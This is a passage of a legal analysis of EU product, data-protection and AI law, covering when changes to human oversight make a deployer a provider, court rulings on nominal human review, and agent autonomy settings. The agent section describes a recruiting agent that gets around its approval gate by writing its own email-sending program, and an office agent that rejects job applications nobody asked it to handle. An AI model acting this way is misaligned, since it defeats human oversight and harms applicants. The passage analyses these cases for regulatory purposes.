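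The 2026 amendment moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act, so the Machinery Regulation will determine who counts as the manufacturer after, for example, a factory changes an AI-guided cutting machine.

### Medical devices and off-label use

The Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, has a lower threshold. Under Article 16(1), a distributor, importer or other person takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in service, or modifies the device in a way that compliance "may be affected". The AI Act uses similar wording only in recital 128. Article 16(1) also has no exception for changes the manufacturer foresaw, but it exempts people who assemble or adapt a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose.

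Doctors often use devices in ways the manufacturer did not intend, a practice called off-label use. Suppose a manufacturer sells software for detecting fractures in adults' X-rays, and a doctor uses it once for a 12-year-old because nothing better is available. On the usual understanding, the doctor does not become a manufacturer, because the device is unchanged and the doctor has made a clinical decision about one patient. National law on medical practice and professional liability sets the limits on such decisions.

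The Regulation mentions off-label use mainly as something for the manufacturer to watch. Under Annex XIV, the manufacturer's clinical follow-up after sale must aim to identify possible systematic misuse or off-label use, to verify that the intended purpose is correct. If hundreds of hospitals use the fracture software for children, the manufacturer may have to test it for children or warn against that use more clearly. Article 7 also forbids the manufacturer from suggesting uses outside the intended purpose for which the device was assessed.

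The outcome is less clear if a hospital adopts a policy of using the software for every child. The Regulation defines intended purpose by the manufacturer's own label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation, so a hospital cannot literally change it by using the device differently. Yet Article 16(1)(b) applies to people other than the manufacturer who change it. Article 3(12) of the AI Act creates the same tension. One solution is to require something like a new statement of purpose. A company that resells the software as a tool for paediatric clinics has made one, but a single doctor who uses it differently has not. The hospital's written policy falls in between, although it is still a decision about how to use the device, not an offer to anyone else.

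Off-label use therefore gives some support to an employer that claims it merely misused its CV-screening system. But off-label use is tolerated because a qualified person judges what an individual patient needs, whereas the employer's script removes the qualified person's judgement from every case. A closer parallel to the doctor is a recruiter who once sends out a batch of rejections without the usual check because the system is about to go down.

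If the hospital rewrites the software so that its findings reach patients without a radiologist's approval, Article 16(1)(c) fits better. The radiologist's approval may be one of the manufacturer's safety measures, so removing it may affect the device's compliance, and the hospital could take on the manufacturer's obligations. It might avoid some of them through Article 5(5), which sets lighter rules for devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house. Among other things, the institution must show that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, and must document the device and review experience with it. The AI Act has no similar route for an employer that builds or rebuilds a system for its own use.

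The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, wrote more detailed guidance on which software changes are significant. It applies to older devices that may stay on sale under transitional rules as long as their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. CERRE describes the guidance's decision flowchart and its examples of significant and non-significant changes, and suggests that the AI Act guidelines could draw on them. Bug fixes and security patches are usually not significant, but a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic function can be. The flowchart also treats a change as significant if a closed-loop algorithm replaces input that the user previously had to give.

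That last category is very similar to the confirmation script. Suppose an insulin pump used to calculate a dose and wait for the patient to approve it, and an update makes it deliver the dose directly. The calculation may be the same, but the change is significant because the pump no longer needs the patient's input. In the CV-screening system, the scores stay the same, but a script makes the click that a recruiter used to make. By analogy, that change would be hard to call minor.

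However, the guidance covers when an older device loses its transitional rights, not when a hospital becomes a manufacturer. It is therefore a closer model for Article 111(2) of the AI Act, on significant changes in the design of older systems, than for Article 25. For AI systems that are medical devices, recital 84 also preserves the more specific rules in the product law. For example, under Article 16(2) of the Medical Device Regulation, translating the instructions or changing the outer packaging does not count as a modification that could affect compliance, provided certain conditions are met.

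### The Cyber Resilience Act

The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, has the wording closest to the AI Act's. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Under Article 3(30), a change after sale is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. CERRE notes that this mirrors the AI Act's structure. The definition lacks the AI Act's exception for foreseen changes, but recital 39 has a similar effect because it refers to risks that the manufacturer did not consider in its risk assessment.

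On 27 July 2026, the Commission released guidance on this definition, which it describes as non-binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance appeared in the Official Journal on 17 November (InfoEUROPA, *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a software update is substantial if it changes the intended purpose, significantly alters the cybersecurity risk profile or affects compliance with the essential requirements.

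When the Commission consulted on the guidance in March, it used two examples that concern human control. In one, a manufacturer sells a system that monitors a production line, with software that includes automated control but has it switched off. The manufacturer's risk assessment covers switching it on later, with an operator override and a safe state to fall back on. The Commission does not consider it a substantial modification when an update switches the control on with those safeguards. This supports the view that an employer may use the setting "confirm automatically below a score of 30" without becoming a provider if the original provider assessed that setting.

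The other example is an app that helps people organise their emails and documents. An update makes it profile users and decide, without their input, which content to promote or suppress. The Commission considers this a substantial modification because a tool under the user's control has become an automated decision-making system. An authority could cite the example to support the conditions reading, under which removing the recruiter changes the CV-screening system's purpose. But the update also adds profiling, so it isn't clear that the loss of user control would have been enough by itself. Both examples concern manufacturers that update their own products.

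Orrick reports that the guidance treats variants of the same software with different configurations or enabled functions as distinct products. Under that approach, a provider that sold the CV-screening system in a "recruiter confirms" edition and an "automatic" edition would have two products to assess. A switch between those modes within a single edition would not necessarily create a second product.

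The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act differ most over customers that modify a product for their own use. Under Article 22 of the Cyber Resilience Act, someone who is not the manufacturer, importer or distributor takes on the manufacturer's role only if they substantially modify the product *and* make it available on the market. A company that weakens the login procedure in software used only by its own staff does not meet the second condition. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if only the current deployer will use it.

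The Cyber Resilience Act also divides responsibility more finely than the AI Act, which transfers responsibility for the whole system to the new provider. Addleshaw Goddard explains that if a modification does not affect the cybersecurity of the whole product, the modifier is responsible only for the modified part, and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. Under a rule like this, an employer with a confirmation script might be responsible for the missing review, while the original provider remained responsible for the scoring. The original provider would then clearly have to warn the employer about unfair scores for parents.

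The Cyber Resilience Act covers a CV-screening system that the customer installs, but generally not one that the customer uses only through a browser, unless it supports the function of another product. The Commission has indicated that later guidance may address how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act.

### Compensation for harm

Safety law determines who must assess a product. If the product injures someone, the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determines who pays. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, expressly including software, that are placed on the market or put into service after that date. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, can be liable as its manufacturer. The injured person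 must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, with the help of some presumptions, but does not have to prove negligence.

Under the Directive, a change is a substantial modification if it meets the threshold set by EU or national product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, Article 4(18) applies a test much like the first two criteria in the Blue Guide. For a high-risk AI system, a court would presumably use the definition in Article 3(23) of the AI Act, so the unresolved question of whether a script is a substantial modification could also affect who pays damages.

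Once the Machinery Regulation applies, a court would use it to decide whether bypassing the guard with tape is a substantial modification. If it is not, the factory is not liable as a manufacturer under the Directive, though it may be liable as an employer under national law. The original manufacturer may still be liable if its guard was too easy to bypass, because that defect existed when the machine was sold. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not normally reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

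A hospital that removes the radiologist's approval from its fracture software is more exposed, because it could be liable as a manufacturer if a patient is harmed because nobody checked a wrong result. Article 11 gives the hospital a defence if it proves that the defect lay in a part of the software that its change did not affect. The hospital could also argue that it never put the modified software "into service", which the Directive uses to mean the first use of a product that was not previously on the market. A patient would reply that a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the text leaves room for both arguments.

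Most rejected job applicants would get no compensation under the Directive, whoever counts as the manufacturer. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, discrimination and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant would normally have to rely on employment, equality or data protection law instead.

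### What carries over to human oversight

An employer's best policy argument against being treated as a provider is the comparison with a bypassed machine guard. If bypassing a safety switch beside a moving blade only breaches the employer's duties, it seems harsh to make the employer a provider for automating a click. The employer can also undo either change in a minute, by removing the key from the switch or deleting the script.

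The wording of the AI Act weakens this argument. In 2023, the legislators limited substantial modifications of machinery to those that require specified new protective measures. In the AI Act, adopted a year later, they required only that a modification affect compliance or change the system's purpose. A court could still read the AI Act narrowly to avoid disproportionate results, but it could not simply apply the machinery test.

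The difference also has a practical reason. The factory knows what the machine should look like with its guard in place, and the work equipment rules require it to restore that state. An AI system may have no comparable minimum for oversight outside the provider's instructions. Treating a deployer that removes oversight as a provider at least forces someone to assess the system without it. This reason is weaker where Article 26 already requires the employer to restore the recruiter's oversight, as in the CV-screening case.

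Assigning fewer people to oversight fits none of these definitions well, since they all concern changes to a product or its purpose. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. If a warehouse assigns one supervisor to 40 such vehicles instead of 10, every vehicle still has that function. Whether the supervisor can cope depends on how the employer organises work, which the workplace safety directives address through duties on risk assessment, training and safe use. Article 26 plays the corresponding role in the AI Act.

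A machine guard protects a tired worker as well as an alert one, but human review depends on the reviewer's attention. The product laws offer tests for whether someone has removed a safeguard, but hardly any for whether a reviewer who is still in place provides one. An inspector can open a machine's gate and see whether the blade stops. If a recruiter confirms 400 rejections a day, the software would look the same whether the recruiter reads every application or none.

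## Court rulings and experiments on nominal human oversight

No court has yet decided under the AI Act whether a recruiter who confirms 400 rejections a day is exercising real oversight. Courts have answered a similar question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and companies accused of breaching it tend to reply that a person was involved. Researchers have also tested whether people who review an AI system's advice catch its mistakes.

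### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. An employer whose script confirms every rejection that its CV-screening system proposes is therefore making decisions that Article 22 covers.

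The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a company might need automated shortlisting if it received tens of thousands of applications for one post. An employer with 400 applications a day across all its vacancies has a weaker case, particularly if three recruiters used to handle them.

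The leading ruling on Article 22 is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the decision of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

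The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a score if calculating it was not a decision, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

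The CJEU did not examine what bank employees did with the scores, so the judgment does not settle how carefully a person must review a score. As a commentary on the law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, whether the score counted as a decision depended on a factual finding about its influence. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the result might have been different.

If recruiters confirm 398 of every 400 proposed rejections, an applicant could argue that the CV-screening system's score plays the same "determining role". The employer could reply that its recruiters agree with the system because it is usually right, but the CJEU did not ask whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate, which weakens that reply. The employer's better argument is that the CJEU was closing a gap between two companies, one that produced the score and one that acted on it, whereas an employer that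 runs the system and sends the rejections is responsible for both.

### What made a reviewer count in the Uber and Ola cases

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. On 4 April 2023, it decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software with dozens of rules flagged possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Uber's protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings.

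In 2021, the lower court had accepted this as "meaningful" human intervention, based on Uber's explanation. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

The Court of Appeal held that Uber had closed three of the accounts by solely automated means, in breach of Article 22. Uber said that its staff in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the staff had spoken to a blocked driver and based their decision on that conversation.

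The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had actually intervened. The software and review procedure were the same for all four drivers, so the documented contact seems to have made the difference. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the chambers of barrister Jacob Turner, describes the ruling as rejecting Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop".

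The court did not require interviews, and an employer can hardly interview everyone it rejects. But a rule that two people must click "confirm" would not be enough. Without interviews, the employer would need other evidence that its recruiters influence the outcome, such as notes on borderline applications or records of proposals they overturned.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three rulings, adds the standard from the 2018 guidelines, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who reads every application would still fail that test if their manager had banned overrides. A recruiter who may overturn any decision but never opens an application would probably fail too, because their involvement is only symbolic.

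The Ola case concerned fraud probability scores, earnings profiles and ride allocation. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report that the lower court had ordered Ola to explain the logic behind one fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right. On appeal, the court again required human monitoring to be meaningful and not a token act, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. It ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge its decisions.

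The court limited this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, which Metikoš criticises because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a company with a genuine reviewer avoids both the prohibition in Article 22 and the duty to explain the algorithm. A company could become subject to both if a court finds that its reviewer is only nominal.

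### The fine against Uber in 2026

Data protection authorities can also penalise a lack of human review without waiting for a driver to sue. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber almost EUR 825 million for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and the duty to inform drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it would be the second-largest GDPR fine yet.

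The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivate those whose ratings stayed low (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)). Its deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, a standard that a review after a complaint would not meet.

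Uber is appealing the fine, which it calls disproportionate. It says its policies include meaningful human intervention and a chance to dispute decisions. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M*, it also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 and ended the practices years ago. The appeal may clarify how much human review Article 22 requires of a large platform, but until it is decided, the fine reflects one authority's interpretation.

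### Thinning review before the AI Act applies

An employer that cuts its recruiters from three to one in December 2026 can breach Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the duty in Article 26(2) of the AI Act to give overseers the necessary support does not yet apply. If the remaining recruiter has 63 seconds per application, confirms every recommendation and leaves no evidence of having considered the applications, a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling could treat the rejections as solely automated. The employer would then need one of the three exceptions in Article 22, and would have to tell applicants about the automated decisions and the logic behind them.

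But Article 22 does not require good review once a decision is no longer solely automated. If the recruiter reads the applications quickly and overturns a few proposals, the decisions are probably not solely automated, even if many mistakes get through. Article 26(2) can require more, because a recruiter who is involved in a decision may still lack the support to review it well.

Article 22 of the GDPR also covers systems that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The university that let a script change exam marks may have no high-risk duties under the AI Act, because the provider had registered the tool as exempt. Its students could still argue that the university changed their final grades by solely automated means. An employer whose CV-screening system is exempt because it was on the market before December 2027 must still comply with the GDPR. The maximum fine for breaching Article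 22 is also higher, at 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act.

In a separate part of its Digital Omnibus, on data protection, the Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that this would move away from the general ban. An employer could then argue more easily that it needs automatic rejections to fill its vacancies. The change would not lower the standard for a reviewer, but whether the reviewer met that standard would matter less.

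That change may not survive. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), written after the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February, the digital rights network EDRi found that the member states' draft appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. Parliament and Council do not seem to have adopted the data protection part, so the present Article 22 still applies.

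### Human review in platform work

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, sets stricter rules for companies such as Uber. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put them into national law. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, and any other equally harmful decision. The exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR do not apply to this requirement, so a platform cannot rely on a driver's consent to automatic deactivation.

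Article 10 also requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee and evaluate the effects of their automated decisions. These staff need the competence, training and authority for the task, including the authority to override decisions, and the Directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this work. Platforms must evaluate these effects at least every two years.

Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and have the platform review certain serious ones, such as a suspension. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, offer adequate compensation.

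The Directive does not apply to an ordinary employer that screens CVs, but the employer and an authority could both cite it in a dispute over Article 26(2) of the AI Act. The employer could argue that the legislators knew how to require sufficient staff and did not do so in the AI Act. The authority could reply that "necessary support" is broader and includes staff. The authority's reading seems better, since support most naturally includes the time to do the job.

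Even the Directive leaves open what it means for a human to "take" a decision. If a platform shows an employee 400 proposed deactivations and a single button to approve them all, an employee who presses it has formally taken all 400 decisions. A court would probably follow the reasoning in the Uber case and ask whether the employee's involvement was more than symbolic.

### Experiments on people who review AI advice

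The court cases show whether a person took part in a decision, but not whether this helped the people affected. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a study similar to the CV-screening example. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic AI system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair.

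Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias based on nationality.

These people departed from the advice almost half the time, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but they did so no more often when the advice was discriminatory. Suppose a recruiter reviews 400 proposed rejections, of which 20 are wrong, and overturns 45% of them without being able to tell which are wrong. The recruiter would overturn 9 of the 20 wrong rejections and 171 of the 380 correct ones. An inspector would probably take the 180 overturned proposals in the log as proof of active oversight.

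The study does not show whether three recruiters would catch more errors than one, because it compared kinds of advice rather than rushed and unhurried reviewers. Its participants also were not deciding about real applicants.

People may follow biased advice much more closely in other settings. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 online participants to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured it, up to 90% of the time. They were not professional recruiters, but the result is worrying because people who chose evenly on their own stopped doing so when they reviewed biased AI recommendations.

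Training does not necessarily solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Half of them received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnoses scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors given error-free advice. The sample is small, and training on the particular faults of one system might work better than a general course.

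More time may help. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to judge a case with AI advice, and those with more time followed wrong advice less often. Workload seems to matter too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people often missed failures of a reliable automated system when they had other tasks to do, but not when monitoring was their only task. A recruiter who also answers email and schedules interviews is closer to the group with other tasks. Neither experiment covers a full working day of reviewing CVs, so they cannot show whether 63 seconds is enough.

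Oversight does work in some settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions drivers who took over when their autonomous car was in danger, and child welfare workers who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and repeated use. One plausible reason for the difference is that a driver can see the car leaving its lane, while a recruiter rarely finds out that a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

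### Where the rulings and the experiments disagree

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The Amsterdam court mainly examined whether Uber's staff had used their power. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had that power and used it, but their decisions did not counteract the bias in the advice.

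A reviewer can therefore satisfy a court without protecting anyone. Conversely, a careful recruiter might overturn almost none of the system's proposals because they are sound, and a court that saw only the logs might suspect that the review was symbolic.

A court that applies the AI Act may need both kinds of evidence. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, and the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, so it should matter whether review changes outcomes. Article 26(2) is closer to the approach in the Uber case, because it requires the deployer to choose competent people and give them training, authority and support. An employer that does all this has a good defence even if its recruiters miss many errors, at least until it learns about the problem.

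### What follows if oversight is weak

Doubts about human oversight are older than the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green wanted public bodies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

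Others conclude from the same evidence that removing poor oversight loses little. Suppose recruiters should catch 15 of the 20 wrong rejections a day, but tests show that they catch only 2. If the employer removes the recruiters, 2 more applicants a day are wrongly rejected, but the employer could spend the several salaries it saves on improving the system. The Joint Research Centre's finding that a fairer system reduced gender bias gives this argument some support. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, likewise argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

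The argument is weaker than it looks. Two extra wrong rejections a day add up to about 500 a year. A low average catch rate can also hide the cases where a recruiter is most useful. If a software update made the system reject everyone with a foreign diploma, even a hurried recruiter might notice within a day, while a script would keep confirming the rejections. Walter's conclusion does not imply that an employer should keep the system and drop the recruiter. If the system is safe only with effective review, and the review is ineffective, the employer has at least as much reason to stop using the system as to drop the recruiter.

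Others conclude that oversight needs better design before anyone removes it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its study, calls for more than human checks to ensure fairness. For the CV-screening system, this might mean that recruiters record their own view before they see the score, or that the provider tests the system for bias and tells recruiters where it fails. There is still little evidence that such changes work, and a redesigned review may be as weak as the old one.

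The law supports the second conclusion for now. Under the AI Act, an employer whose recruiters miss most errors has reason to doubt that they have the necessary support, but it may not stop following the instructions. It could plant errors, as AESIA suggests, and compare its current review process with a redesigned one. If neither caught many of the errors, it could take the results to the provider and ask for a new assessment, or become a provider itself and do its own. It would then have to show that the system is safe with less review, which is harder than showing that its recruiters miss errors.

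## AI agents whose autonomy the deployer can set

The CV-screening system has one confirmation step, which the employer either keeps or removes. An AI agent, which uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, may take several actions for each applicant, and its deployer can usually choose which of them a person must confirm. Providers sell this choice as a feature. An employer that lets its agent take more actions without confirmation may therefore be using the product as intended or breaking the law, depending on what the provider assessed and documented.

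### How a deployer sets an agent's autonomy

Suppose an employer buys a recruiting agent that reads applications, checks professional licences in an official register, ranks the applicants, books interviews and sends rejections. In the approval setting, the employer chooses whether a person must approve all of these actions, only the rejections, or none.

Users can finely adjust the autonomy of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they can approve each action by hand, write "allow rules" that let certain commands run without a prompt, or skip the permission checks altogether. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes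 back to asking the user. A company's administrator can set a default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off.

Permissions determine which tools and data the agent can use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises emails, which needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. The employer can also set limits, such as 50 rejections a day or EUR 200 a month for job advertisements.

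Standing instructions are text that the agent receives with every task, for example "ask a recruiter before rejecting anyone with a foreign diploma". They are the weakest form of control because a language model might not follow them. An employer that replaces an approval step with an instruction to be careful therefore weakens its control over the agent. Nannini and colleagues want the limits enforced outside the model, so that an agent that must not delete files has no tool for deleting them.

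One setting can also undermine another. Suppose the recruiting agent must ask for approval before it uses its "send rejection" tool, but may run any program it writes. It could then write a short program that sends the emails, and no recruiter would see an approval request. Anthropic found that about 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had left a similar opening through allow rules for programming languages such as Python, which in practice permit almost any command. An employer could lose its approval step in this way without changing the approval setting, and perhaps without noticing.

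### What users do with these settings

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users reach the higher level after roughly 750 sessions.

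Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that users interrupted at the right moments. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so part of the rise could come from their leaving.

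By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Users who did see permission prompts approved 97% of them, possibly because most of the commands were harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, so they were willing to disagree when they had something substantial to read.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

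Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose. Still, the decline over a session is large and fits the older experiments on automation bias and workload.

Anthropic could see only the individual actions that other companies' agents requested through its programming interface. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these estimates, and human involvement could mean anything from carefully approving an action to starting the task and leaving.

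In the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations, according to Nannini and colleagues. This suggests that many customers have little published information to go on when they choose an agent's autonomy setting, though the figures do not show which settings customers choose.

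### From coding to hiring

None of these data separate out high-risk uses. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A programmer who approves a bad change may find out when the program fails, but a recruiter who makes a bad decision rarely gets such feedback.

The low share of irreversible actions would not hold for the recruiting agent either. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and a rejection email is similar. Suppose the agent takes six actions for each of 400 applications a day, and 300 of them end in a rejection email. Then 300 of its 2,400 actions, or 12.5%, are irreversible in this sense, about fifteen times the share in the sample.

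The figures also do not measure how often deployers break the rules, because they do not record what the provider's instructions allowed. A session with full automatic approval might be lawful for one agent and a breach for another. But the figures are good evidence that a provider who offers a way to skip approvals can foresee that many customers will use it.

### How the AI Act covers agents

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the European Commission's AI Act service desk, explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent is therefore high-risk under the same conditions as any other system, and its provider and deployer then have the same duties. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

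The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people. A recruiting agent that chats with applicants must therefore make clear that it is an AI system.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a tool that only books interviews or only organises CVs in a searchable database is exempt from the high-risk rules. But the Commission treats several AI systems as one if they jointly influence a decision, and this expressly includes agents that work through linked actions. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the recruiting agent into one that reads, one that ranks and one that writes emails. Only functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision can remain exempt.

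An approval step in one part of a chain of agents may depend on what happened earlier. A recruiter who approves the final email without seeing that the first agent misread a licence number provides little oversight. The law firm Bristows points out that when agents hand tasks to one another, nobody may see the intermediate steps that the Act assumes someone will review.

The draft is even stricter with agents that providers market for almost any use. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. This makes the system high-risk. The exclusion must be clear, concrete and the same in the terms of service, sales material and technical documentation. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a "very significant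 expansion" of the high-risk rules that could affect both providers and deployers of chatbots and agents.

The final guidelines may soften this rule, and they will not bind the courts. A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and that not mentioning hiring doesn't amount to intending it. The Commission would presumably answer that a company advertising an agent "for every task in your office" has included hiring.

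The deeming rule can help an employer. If a general office agent already counts as high-risk because its provider never excluded hiring, an employer that uses it to screen applicants has not given it a new purpose and remains a deployer. The provider is in breach for selling a high-risk system without a conformity assessment. If the provider excluded hiring everywhere, the employer is much more likely to become the provider.

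Nannini and colleagues think the provider of a general agent platform should go beyond consistent wording and either restrict high-risk uses both contractually and technically, or design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses could trigger. A statement that the product is not for high-risk use is not enough if a customer can connect it to a recruitment database in a few clicks. The Commission's draft does not expressly require a technical block, but a provider that has one will more easily show that it meant to exclude high-risk use.

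### Agents that enter hiring without a decision

CERRE raises a problem that neither approach solves. A general-purpose agent connected to a company's information systems may start contributing to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for one. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to "clear my inbox", and the agent declines 25 of the 40 job applications it finds there. The agent has selected job applicants, which is a high-risk use, although neither the manager nor the provider decided that it should.

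CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on who is responsible. The provision applies to deployers that "modify" the intended purpose, which suggests that the deployer has to take some action. A company probably has not done so if its agent unexpectedly handles applications in an inbox for one afternoon. If the company finds out and lets the agent continue, its position is much weaker, because it has then accepted the new use.

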